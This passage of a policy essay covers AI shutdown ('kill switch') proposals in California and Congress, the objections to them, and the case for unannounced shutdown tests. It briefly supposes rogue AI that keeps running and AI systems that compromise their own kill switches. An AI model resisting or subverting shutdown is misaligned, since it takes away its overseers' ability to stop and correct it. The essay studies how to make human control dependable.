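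The resulting advice came out in mid-November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down, and a power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters lists a recommendation that developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A demonstration is better evidence than a written plan, but one success in front of an invited audience would be much weaker evidence than repeated drills at times the verifier chooses.

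Lawmakers have begun to turn the advice into bills. On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted legislation, and he promised another executive order the following week to speed up the preparations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. But the new legislature meets only briefly on 7 December, then adjourns until 4 January. The legislative expert Chris Micheli expects it to take up AI regulation in January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

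### Objections to compulsory kill switches

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. This objection is strongest against a rule that only requires a switch to exist, because a company can meet it with a switch that doesn't work. Requiring test results would set a better minimum, but companies could still choose easy tests, so an outsider should choose some of them.

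Thierer also thinks the government is more likely to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion in time. Lieu replies that the government already intervenes, but without suitable rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline as a result. Lieu argues that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The depot has the same reason to set its time limits before a truck fails.

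The bill does allow smaller steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities, and it requires a proportionate order. It offers less protection against a mistaken order. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The California proposal has more safeguards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, and a court could suspend it.

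Others object to who would control the switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants companies to control it and the government to stay out, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The federal bill is closer to his position than its name suggests. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to a company's servers and that the company would carry out the order. This avoids creating a government switch that an intruder could use. But the order works only if the company's override channel works, which strengthens the case for testing that channel.

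FOX 13 Seattle also reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, considers a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Gates is right that a switch is useless if nobody notices the problem. But monitoring alone doesn't stop anything, and it's reasonable to expect a company to have both. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, supports the California plan partly because it would require switches that a company's own AI systems can't compromise. He treats speed as essential in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, since AI may soon do most of the work of developing its successors. If so, a switch that passed its test in January might not stop the model that a company runs in June, and each new model would need a new test.

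Cutting the electricity is not a reliable substitute for these tests. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US officials could not do this both quickly and lawfully today. Officials might not know which buildings the system was running in, and in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. A regulator could start to address this by asking each company to stop a running model on an unannounced date, while an outside inspector records when the last process ends and which credentials still work.
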